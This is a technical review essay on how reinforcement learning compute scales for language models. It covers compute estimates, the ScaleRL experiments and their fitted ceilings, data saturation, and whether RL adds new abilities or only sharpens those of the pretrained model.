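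Ord estimates that by November 2025 developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. By Ord's estimates, a millionfold increase in RL compute is worth 100 times more pretraining, or roughly one GPT generation. RL had therefore delivered about a generation's worth of progress for no more than twice the training compute, if these figures are right. This counts against the premise that the gains since late 2024 came mostly from more training compute.

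RL compute can't grow a millionfold again with so little effect on the total. Starting from equal amounts of RL and pretraining, another such increase would multiply total training compute by about half a million (Ord rounds this to a million). For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, Ord calculates that the company would have to replace every chip with five data centres as large as the one it has, and use five years of the world's electricity production. In October, Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability before further RL scaling required a large increase in total compute. In the November version, he allows for "another jump or two", from a further 10 or 100 times more RL compute.

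Ord's figures also imply a best way to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and RL. If a model's capability rises with the logarithm of each kind of compute, and a tenfold increase in RL compute brings a third of the gain that a tenfold increase in pretraining compute does, then RL should get a third as much compute as pretraining, whatever the size of the budget. At that ratio, a little more compute brings the same gain in either use. A developer already there would do best to keep the ratio as its budget grows.

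Experiments on small models suggest that the best split of compute between pretraining and RL depends on the total budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) took models at different stages of pretraining and spent the rest of a fixed budget on RL. With small budgets, it was best to spend nearly everything on pretraining, but the best share for RL rose as the budget grew. However, each comparison held model size constant, which limits the gains from more pretraining. A developer with a larger budget would normally pretrain a larger model too.

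### How the share of RL grew

The best figures come from DeepSeek. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training R1-Zero used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for training the base model, including 2.664 million for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues round the R1-Zero figure to 100,000 and put it at 3.75% of pretraining. Training R1 took another 41,000 GPU-hours, and creating fine-tuning examples took 5,000. Excluding preparatory experiments on a smaller model, the whole project used 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.5% of pretraining, at a rental cost of $294,000.

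In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that R1's reasoning training cost about $1 million, or about 20% of the cost of pretraining. The estimate was several times too high, even though DeepSeek discloses more than most developers, so estimates for more secretive companies should have wide margins of error. Even the 3.75% figure probably overstates RL's share of the arithmetic, because it is based on hours, and chips are idle more of the time in RL than in pretraining.

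Some models with strong scores used much less RL compute. Epoch AI estimates that it was equal to under 1% of pretraining compute for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which scored about as well as R1, and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. But Nvidia first fine-tuned its model on reasoning written by R1, and Microsoft fine-tuned its model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. The estimates don't include the RL compute used to train R1 and o3-mini.

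RL compute rose quickly at the largest companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote in January 2025 that RL spending was still small for everyone, and that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. OpenAI's tenfold increase from o1 to o3 took about four months. In June, SemiAnalysis still described RL spending as generally small next to pretraining. A month later, xAI presented Grok 4 with a chart showing RL compute about equal to pretraining compute.

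OpenAI hasn't published the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 probably used less training compute in total than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model. In Epoch AI's illustration, $2 million of the new kind of post-training on top of $20 million of pretraining performs as well as $2 million of the old kind on top of $200 million. Post-training rises from 1% to 10% of pretraining only because pretraining shrinks. OpenAI then increased post-training as far as its time and data allowed, so the ratio for GPT-5 was probably higher than 10%. Ord thought in November that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic weren't yet using as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, but were probably close. These estimates put post-training compute between a tenth of pretraining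 compute and nearly the same amount.

DeepSeek scaled up post-training more slowly. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, and attributes open models' weakness on hard tasks partly to too little post-training compute. By contrast, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports Cursor's disclosure that its Composer 1.5 used more compute for RL than for pretraining the base model.

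The share became harder to define in 2026. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained specialist models by RL in separate fields, then used on-policy distillation in place of the RL stage that used to follow. This distillation also uses rollouts, so its compute could reasonably be counted as either RL or distillation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of its post-training gains to larger and more varied sets of checkable tasks, with no new training algorithm. Producing and filtering these tasks also takes compute, which a count of the final RL run leaves out. The omission may be large, since Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research and development compute at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, as they did at OpenAI.

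### A one-time boost

Epoch AI predicted in May 2025 that growth in RL compute would soon slow. If RL compute kept increasing tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with the largest training runs in about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year. The slowdown would be abrupt, since a tenfold increase every four months is a thousandfold increase a year.

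The prediction that RL would catch up held for some companies. xAI reached that point within two months, earlier than Epoch AI expected, and Cursor had reached it by May 2026, but DeepSeek was still at little more than 10% in December 2025. The slowdown that should follow can be predicted almost from arithmetic alone, but the leading companies don't publish their RL budgets, so outsiders can't tell exactly when it happened or how sharp it was.

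Epoch AI also thought that progress in reasoning might slow at that point, and the fast progress of 2026 doesn't settle whether its forecast about RL was right. SemiAnalysis attributes 18 months of OpenAI's gains to post-training and more RL compute on a single base model, and reports that the company has since fixed its pretraining problems. Newer models can therefore improve through better base models even if RL compute is growing more slowly. Epoch AI also acknowledged that most of the progress in reasoning might come from better data and algorithms, in which case a slowdown in compute would matter less.

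Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, argues that the growth of RL gave AI progress a one-time boost. While RL was catching up, models improved both because companies had more compute and because they were moving it into a new and productive use. Once RL has caught up, only the general growth in compute is left to drive progress. Nesov estimates that the boost puts models less than a year ahead of the older trend in the length of task they can complete, after which progress returns to its former pace. Extending trend lines that include 2025 past that point would therefore be misleading.

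Ord's exchange rates imply a boost of similar size. By the cube rule, a hundredfold rise in RL compute, from 1% of pretraining compute to 100%, is worth multiplying pretraining compute by about 4.6. At fourfold growth a year, that takes about thirteen months. The boost is larger if RL counts for more than Ord thinks or started from a smaller share.

Nesov also expects the general growth in training compute to slow. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the raw computing power of the largest training systems is growing about 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies keep spending more on them. At that pace a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become enormously profitable. Once spending stops rising, computing power would grow only as computation gets cheaper, or about 1.4-fold a year. It would have grown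 about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

The case for a one-time boost is strong on the amount of compute but weaker on capability, because it assumes that a given increase in RL compute will keep producing the same gain. When Nesov wrote the essay in the first half of 2025, there was no public evidence that RL remained useful beyond a modest amount of training, and Nesov expected the uncertainty to last until about 2028. If SemiAnalysis is right about OpenAI's base model, RL stayed useful for much longer than the evidence showed at the time.

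A company with a fixed stock of chips would be in a harder position than the one Nesov describes. If it had already raised RL to its best share of the budget, it would get no further boost from raising that share and no gains from growth in total compute.

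## What controlled experiments show about slopes and ceilings

OpenAI's charts show scores rising with compute, but they don't show how the company trained its models or on which problems. Other researchers have published experiments that report these details and change one design choice at a time. Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran the largest of these, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how reinforcement learning scales and to develop a training recipe called ScaleRL.

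### The ScaleRL curve

Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 math problems. Each training step used 48 problems and 16 rollouts per problem. Every 100 steps, the team measured the model's pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. Tests of single design choices took about 4,000 GPU-hours each, later comparisons took 16,000, and the longest run took 100,000.

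Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R$ is the pass rate after compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. The ceiling $A$ is the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and $B$ determines how sharply the curve rises around that point.

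Take a run with invented values of $R_0$ = 0.30, $A$ = 0.61 and $B$ = 1.5:

| Compute | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × C_mid | 0.31 | |
| C_mid | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 10 × C_mid | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 100 × C_mid | 0.61 | 0.01 |

After two equal gains in a row, the next tenfold increase in compute brings almost nothing, so the slope of a recipe changes with compute. Straight lines like those Ord drew through OpenAI's charts can describe the middle of such a curve but not its ends.

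Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and used it to forecast the rest. The later results fell close to the forecast. The fitted values were $A$ = 0.645, $B$ = 1.70 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ ≈ 10,900 GPU-hours, which imply that the run had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by the end, at 100,000.

### What raises the ceiling and what saves time

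The team started from a recipe close to GRPO and tested changes to it. One of the most effective was using 32-bit numbers in the output layer, which produces the token probabilities. This reduced rounding errors and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. In large RL systems, some chips generate rollouts and others compute the updates, using different software. Both hold the same model, but small rounding differences make them assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Each update depends on the ratio of those two probabilities, so the errors distort what the model learns.

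Changing the loss, the formula that turns rewards into parameter updates, was also effective. GRPO and a popular variant, DAPO, limit how far an update can change a token's probability, and a token that passes the limit stops contributing. A newer loss called CISPO caps the token's weight instead, so the model still learns from it. CISPO had a much higher ceiling than DAPO. It was also easier to use, because doubling its cap from 4 to 8 made no significant difference, while DAPO's ceiling depended on its exact limit.

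Larger models, longer rollouts and larger batches also raised the ceiling:

| Version of ScaleRL | Ceiling (A) | C_mid, in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Rollouts of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Three repeats of the standard run gave ceilings within about 0.015 of each other, so the team treats differences under 0.02 as noise. Scout overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute, but the two models also have different architectures, so size may not explain the whole difference.

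Other changes mainly affected speed. Asynchronous generation reduces the time chips sit idle, so the run approaches its ceiling sooner. Three ways of normalising the advantages performed about equally well. A curriculum that drops each problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time saves compute that would otherwise produce no learning.

It isn't always clear whether a change raises the ceiling or speeds up training, though. In the first tests the curriculum also raised the fitted ceiling, but Khatri and colleagues list it under training efficiency in their conference slides. They list asynchronous generation there too, although they credit it with raising the ceiling in an appendix to the paper.

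When the team combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, every version ended within 0.02 of the same ceiling, including those without 32-bit precision or CISPO. Going back to DAPO's loss mostly slowed training, with $B$ falling from 2.01 to 1.77. The precision fix had raised the ceiling of a weaker recipe by 0.09, but it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model with the other improvements in place, although it still helped Scout. Some of these techniques seem to protect training from the same problems, so adding up their separate gains would overstate their combined effect.

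### Why short tests can pick the wrong recipe

Khatri and colleagues also compared ScaleRL with four existing recipes: DeepSeek's GRPO, DAPO, Mistral's recipe for Magistral, and MiniMax's recipe for MiniMax-M1. The Magistral recipe resembles DAPO but adds asynchronous generation. The MiniMax recipe already included CISPO and the precision fix. ScaleRL, which combines existing techniques, had the highest fitted ceiling, at 0.61. The GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many rollouts were hitting the length limit before reaching an answer.

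The team reimplemented all four recipes on its own model and problems, so the ranking might differ with other models or problems. But it gave DAPO and MiniMax a larger batch than ScaleRL, which, if anything, should have helped them.

Some recipes that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones, because a recipe can rise quickly towards a low ceiling. The fitted values for the two batch sizes illustrate this. If both runs start from a pass rate of 0.30, which is an assumption, the formula gives:

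| GPU-hours | Batch size 768 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The larger batch scores higher only after about 38,000 GPU-hours. A larger batch gives a more reliable update but allows fewer updates in the same time, so it does badly in a short test. A developer who chose the batch size with the higher score after 4,000 or even 16,000 GPU-hours would pick the wrong one for a long run. According to the slides, training for longer cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling.

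### Better recipes at the same compute

These results support the view that software can bring large gains without more chips. They also show why a single compute-equivalent gain may not describe an improvement well. Suppose the precision fix changes only the ceiling, from 0.52 to 0.61, and the other values are those of the invented run above. The old recipe then needs 3.1 times as much compute as the new one to reach a pass rate of 0.50, and 4.6 times as much to reach 0.51. It can't reach 0.53 with any amount of compute, so the gain for that target is infinite.

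Within a single recipe, however, the returns from more compute eventually shrink to almost nothing. At that point, a company with a fixed stock of chips would gain little by training for longer and a good deal by finding a better recipe.

Finding an improvement takes compute too. The whole project used more than four times as many GPU-hours as its longest run. Some improvements help only developers who can afford long runs. Longer rollouts and larger batches both raised the performance ceiling, but they more than quadrupled the compute needed to get halfway to it.

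### Whether the ceiling is real

A fitted ceiling predicts performance at compute levels nobody has used, and it depends on the choice of formula. Researchers usually fit pretraining results with a power law, in which the remaining gap to the limit shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of their longest run, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead lowered the prediction to 0.74. An S-shaped curve fitted to the same data predicted 0.645 both times, and the run levelled off near 0.65.

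Yet Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that a power law with no ceiling below 100% fitted their results very well. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, and fitted

$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N},$$

where $L$ is the share of test problems the model fails, $N$ is its number of parameters, and $E(N)$ sets its starting level. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces failures by the same proportion. That proportion depends on $k(N)$, which grows with model size but approaches a limit, $K_{\max}$. The fit was good enough to predict the 72-billion-parameter model's progress from smaller models, and the same formula worked for Llama 3.

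Both studies found that larger models gain more from RL compute and that early results can predict later ones. Tan and colleagues also found that the advantage of size levels off beyond about 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, their 32-billion-parameter model initially beat the 72-billion one because it could take more training steps. The studies' conclusions about the ceiling differ, probably because Tan and colleagues measured the period of rapid improvement, when an S-shaped curve has not yet started to flatten and looks much like a power law.

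*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* does not estimate ceilings for most of its models because their runs were too short to reach a plateau. Instead, it fits a straight line against the logarithm of compute and treats the result as valid only over the measured range.

A good fit to the first part of a training run doesn't show whether a ceiling is near. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and programming. The S-shaped curve and the straight line fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. When the researchers continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run began to level off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were also less reliable for programming and planning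 tests than for mathematics.

The largest developers publish little about how RL performance scales. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model's success on training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and that it also improved smoothly on problems outside the training data. This suggests that a well-funded run can keep improving for some time. But the announcement gives no compute figures, and steps may use more compute as a run goes on if the rollouts get longer.

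There are other reasons not to apply ScaleRL's ceilings to frontier models. Some of the flattening could occur because no pass rate can exceed 1, although ceilings of 0.61 to 0.71 are too low for that to be the immediate cause. The pass rate on held-out problems can also be a poor guide to general ability. In runs with small batches, it kept rising after scores on outside tests had stalled. The longest run was also small by commercial standards, since Grok 4's 200,000 chips could supply its 100,000 GPU-hours in half an hour.

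*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the same S-shaped curve to a theorem-proving system and finds that leaving out parts of the data moves the estimated ceiling by about 1.1%. It uses the ceiling as an extra way to compare methods, but not as a substitute for long runs.

### Running out of useful problems

The ScaleRL runs went through the same problems many times, since a single pass took only about 1,500 GPU-hours. Some of the flattening may therefore come from the problems rather than from reinforcement learning itself. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) reports that by step 80 of one run, 443 more problems had become too easy to teach the model anything.

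*RLVE* (2025) gives the clearest evidence that a model that has plateaued on one set of problems can still improve on new ones. It started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had largely stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised the model's average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 0.49 percentage points. Training it instead on new environments, which generate problems and adjust their difficulty to the model, raised the score by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours.

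*Golden Goose* (2026) also restarted progress in a model that had stopped improving, by turning ordinary internet text into about 700,000 new tasks. It found that stronger models exhaust a set of problems sooner and more severely, so a frontier developer may need new tasks at a faster rate as its models improve. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) attributes sustained programming gains in a commercial-scale model to a growing supply of tasks, which exceeded 100,000. The gains carried over to mathematics and general reasoning.

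Models can train on the same problems repeatedly without doing much worse, up to a point. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how often each problem appeared. Training 25 times on a small set of problems worked about as well as training once on a set 25 times larger, but 100 repetitions led to overfitting, where a model learns its training problems at the expense of new ones. This is compatible with the results of *RLVE*, whose model had already received far more training and had little left to learn from its old problems.

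Better methods can also get more training value from problems a model has nearly mastered. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts rollouts from the opening of a failed attempt. The model then has to recover from a mistake, so it fails more often and the scores become informative again. When progress levelled off, collecting fresh failures from the improved model brought further gains. A developer could do this with its existing chips and problems.

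### More rollouts, more tasks or more environments

Compute can also go to more rollouts per problem. In ScaleRL, using 8, 16, 24 or 32 rollouts per problem made little difference as long as the total batch stayed the same. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger numbers in experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours. It found that the best number rises with the compute budget until it levels off, at about 512 on the easier problems and at a lower number on harder ones. Both results can be right, because Khatri and colleagues tested a narrow range in ScaleRL and expected that larger batches might show clearer differences.

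Extra rollouts mainly make the model more consistent on easy problems and help it find rare successes on hard ones. They also make progress more even across problems, since updates that help with one problem can make the model worse at another. But they don't replace a varied training set. With 6,000 problems, performance kept improving up to 512 rollouts per problem, whereas with only 500 problems the model overfitted at 512.

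For agents, variety seems to matter even more. An agent's environment includes the tools it can use, the state those tools change and the program that checks the result. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, separately varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of rollouts for each combination of the two. They measured loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate, and fitted

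$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty,$$

where $D$ is the quantity they varied and $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large it gets. A higher $\alpha$ means faster improvement. For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a programming tool, the results imply the following effects of a 32-fold increase:

| What increases 32-fold | α | Fall in removable loss | Rollout tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
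| Environments | 0.41 | 76% | about the same |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 59% | about the same |
| Rollouts per combination | 0.11 | 32% | about 32 times as many |

The percentages refer to $KD^{-\alpha}$, the part of the loss that each kind of increase can remove, so they aren't shares of a common total. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and field that He and colleagues tested. In another comparison, two runs with equal compute differed by 14 percentage points in success rate because they divided their data differently. Adding tasks helped little when there were few environments.

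Smaller studies also find that variety helps, but within limits. In *Agent World Model* (2026), training on 10 environments made an agent much worse, while 100 brought substantial gains and 526 brought more. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of environments from zero to nearly 2,000, and the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Most of the improvement came before 500 environments.

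Adding environments hardly changes how much compute a training run uses, so it is a promising way to make progress with a fixed stock of chips, especially if AI systems can build the environments themselves. Building them would take some compute, and synthetic data may help only up to a point. He et al. estimate that performance starts to collapse when synthetic environments outnumber real ones by about 9 to 1, and synthetic tasks outnumber real ones by about 3 to 1.

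## Whether pretraining sets the limit

New tasks and environments can get a model that has stopped improving to improve again, but pretraining may set a limit that they can't raise. Post-training gains could be compute gains in a second sense if reinforcement learning (RL) only brings out abilities that the base model already has. RL would then seem to need little compute because most of the compute behind the result was used in pretraining. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would eventually run out of abilities to bring out and would need a better base model.

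### One attempt and many attempts

Researchers test this idea by giving the base model many chances at each problem. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k,$$

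so a 2% chance on one attempt becomes a 99% chance over 256 attempts. Since nobody knows $p$ in practice, researchers generate $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of $k$ of them would include a success, which is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

Suppose a test has four problems, and RL changes the model's chances on each attempt as follows:

| Problem | Base model | After RL |
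|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 95% |
| B | 10% | 80% |
| C | 2% | 45% |
| D | 0% | 0% |
| **Pass@1** | 10.5% | 55% |
| **Pass@256** | 75% | 75% |

A single attempt is now about five times as likely to succeed, but with 256 attempts the model solves the same three problems as before.

RL can even lower pass@k. If it had pushed problem C down to 0%, pass@1 would still have risen to 44%, but pass@256 would have fallen to 50%. This can happen because RL trains the model only on the rollouts it samples. A rare correct approach that appears in none of them isn't reinforced, and it becomes rarer as training shifts the model toward its more common approaches.

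### Evidence that RL only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with RL-trained versions of the same models on six mathematics benchmarks. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Tests of programming and visual reasoning showed the same trend.

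The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and followed both measures as training went on:

| RL steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
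| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. An RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts may sometimes reach the right number by luck. To check, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school-level problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. Luck is also an unlikely explanation in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test.

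RL can be very useful even if it only sharpens the model. Someone who can't check answers can't pick out the one correct attempt among 256. Even with an automatic checker, a model that succeeds 2% of the time needs 50 attempts on average, while one that succeeds 45% of the time needs about two. So on problem C in the example, RL cuts the inference compute per solved problem by a factor of more than 20, if attempts stay the same length.

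*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) breaks down the pass@1 gains of 20 published RL models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It splits each gain into finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus any losses of the same kind. At tight limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing in time. The starting models closed most of that gap when given more tokens. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

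Most of those few new successes were doubtful. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and just five held up after more attempts or a closer reading. But the definition of a new success excludes problems that the starting model never solved if it ran out of tokens on them at least once, and these accounted for between a tenth and a third of the gain. The starting models had also already learned to write long chains of reasoning, so RL may have had less to teach them.

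### Longer training and agents

Researchers at Nvidia argued in 2025 that longer training could expand the set of problems a model can solve. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using ProRL, a method that includes several measures to keep a model exploring during long RL runs. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included several of ProRL's developers, then compared the trained model with its starting model, giving each up to thousands of attempts per problem. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 problems that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

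The results varied greatly by type of puzzle. On hard graph-colouring problems, ProRL's success rate on a single attempt was 96%, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% on a single attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40% and ProRL only 30%. On three other types of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. Longer training can therefore add abilities, though Yang found almost no relationship between the length of training and the number of newly solved problems. *BroRL* (2025) reports that ProRL's gains eventually stalled, and that raising the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 512 brought further progress in less time.

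Cursor's results for Composer 2 are more favourable to RL. Cursor found that the model's average score and its best score out of K attempts both rose throughout RL, on held-out tasks and on the company's own benchmark of real programming work. It concluded that training was widening the range of correct solutions the model could reach. How strongly the results support that conclusion depends on the size of K, because RL also raised pass@k for small k in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. But Composer 2 started from a model with about a trillion parameters, far larger than those in the academic studies.

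The type of task may also explain the difference, since Composer 2 is an agent. A base model may never put together the right sequence of actions, however many times it tries. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found that an RL-trained agent's lead over its base model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of the pattern in mathematics. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that RL agents stayed ahead as attempts increased. In *KARL* (2026), an agent's best score from two attempts exceeded its base model's best from sixteen, though sixteen attempts are too few to show everything a base model can do.

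RL can also expand what a model solves without many rounds of interaction. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. With 256 attempts per problem, the RL model solved 96.3% of the problems and its starting model solved 85.7%. The RL model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so more attempts might narrow it further. But the starting model solved fewer problems with 256 attempts than the RL model did with eight.

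### Problems the base model never solves

Artificial problems allow a cleaner test, because researchers can make sure that pretraining didn't cover them. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted puzzles from an old computer game about sorting robots and wrote them in a new programming notation. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each. Ordinary RL failed because no rollout ever succeeded. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and the model began to produce occasional complete solutions. When they went back to pass-or-fail rewards, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100%.

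*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes an experiment that controlled everything a small model had seen. In pretraining, the model learned rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". During RL, it learned to combine these steps and replace "bae" with "a" directly. At the two highest levels of difficulty, the base model failed all 32 problems in 1,024 attempts, but the RL model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. These problems were hard because the step-by-step solution didn't fit within the token limit, so RL had mainly taught the model to combine known steps into shorter solutions. A similar experiment, in which a pretrained Qwen model had to simplify logic circuits, gave a similar result.

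The two sides of the dispute may therefore be describing the same process. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL may create new abilities without adding new knowledge, by making each step more reliable. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, each of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes the task about once in 4.5 million attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in 21% of attempts. The base model could already do each step, but it was unlikely to complete the whole task in any realistic number of attempts. This could explain why RL appears to add more for agents, whose tasks have many steps.

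*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) shows that the result depends on the problems used for RL. Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained small models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. When they ran RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, pass@128 on harder problems rose by as much as 42%. They suggest that the studies of standard mathematics and programming benchmarks found only sharpening because pretraining had already covered those subjects well.

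Fine-tuning before RL may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL applied directly to partly pretrained models raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL applied after fine-tuning on worked solutions raised only pass@1.

A flat pass@k can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* trained its models on chess, where the researchers could track the probability of every legal move. Pass@16 stayed nearly flat during RL for the larger models. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes moved a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

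### Why RL needs a good base model

A model with success rate $p$ on a problem needs about $1/p$ rollouts to produce its first correct one. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, that is about a million tokens if the success rate is 1 in 100, and about 10 billion if it is 1 in a million. Until the model produces a correct rollout, it learns nothing from the problem. Better pretraining can raise $p$ on many problems at once, so the same RL compute produces more correct rollouts.

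A poor base model can also learn a bad strategy from RL. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that RL can get stuck on such a strategy if flawed reasoning sometimes produces the right answer. If the model is unlikely to complete the rest of a solution correctly, choosing the right step brings no clear advantage, so training may strengthen the flawed approach instead.

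However, the model may need only a little preparation. Zhang and colleagues varied how often their models saw simple problems set in an unfamiliar context during pretraining. When these problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, RL failed to carry skills over to that context, but it succeeded when they made up about 1% or more. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added help after pretraining. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on teacher-written solutions to about 20 problems near the edge of its ability, then continued with RL. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. A frontier developer may have no stronger model to write such solutions, but it could still use partial credit or start with easier problems.

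Cursor tested whether a better base model leads to better results after RL. It gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model three different amounts of additional pretraining, mostly on code, followed by a little fine-tuning and identical RL runs. Versions with lower loss (error in predicting code) before RL had higher reward afterwards. With only three versions, the test shows the direction of the relationship but not its exact form.

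The chess experiments covered many more combinations, with models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters. Lower pretraining loss correlated with better results after RL, and the correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as RL compute increased. Models pretrained on more data also improved more with each tenfold increase in RL compute. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. Pretraining therefore seems to affect both a model's performance at the start of RL and how quickly it improves as RL compute grows. In ScaleRL, a larger model also had a higher performance ceiling.

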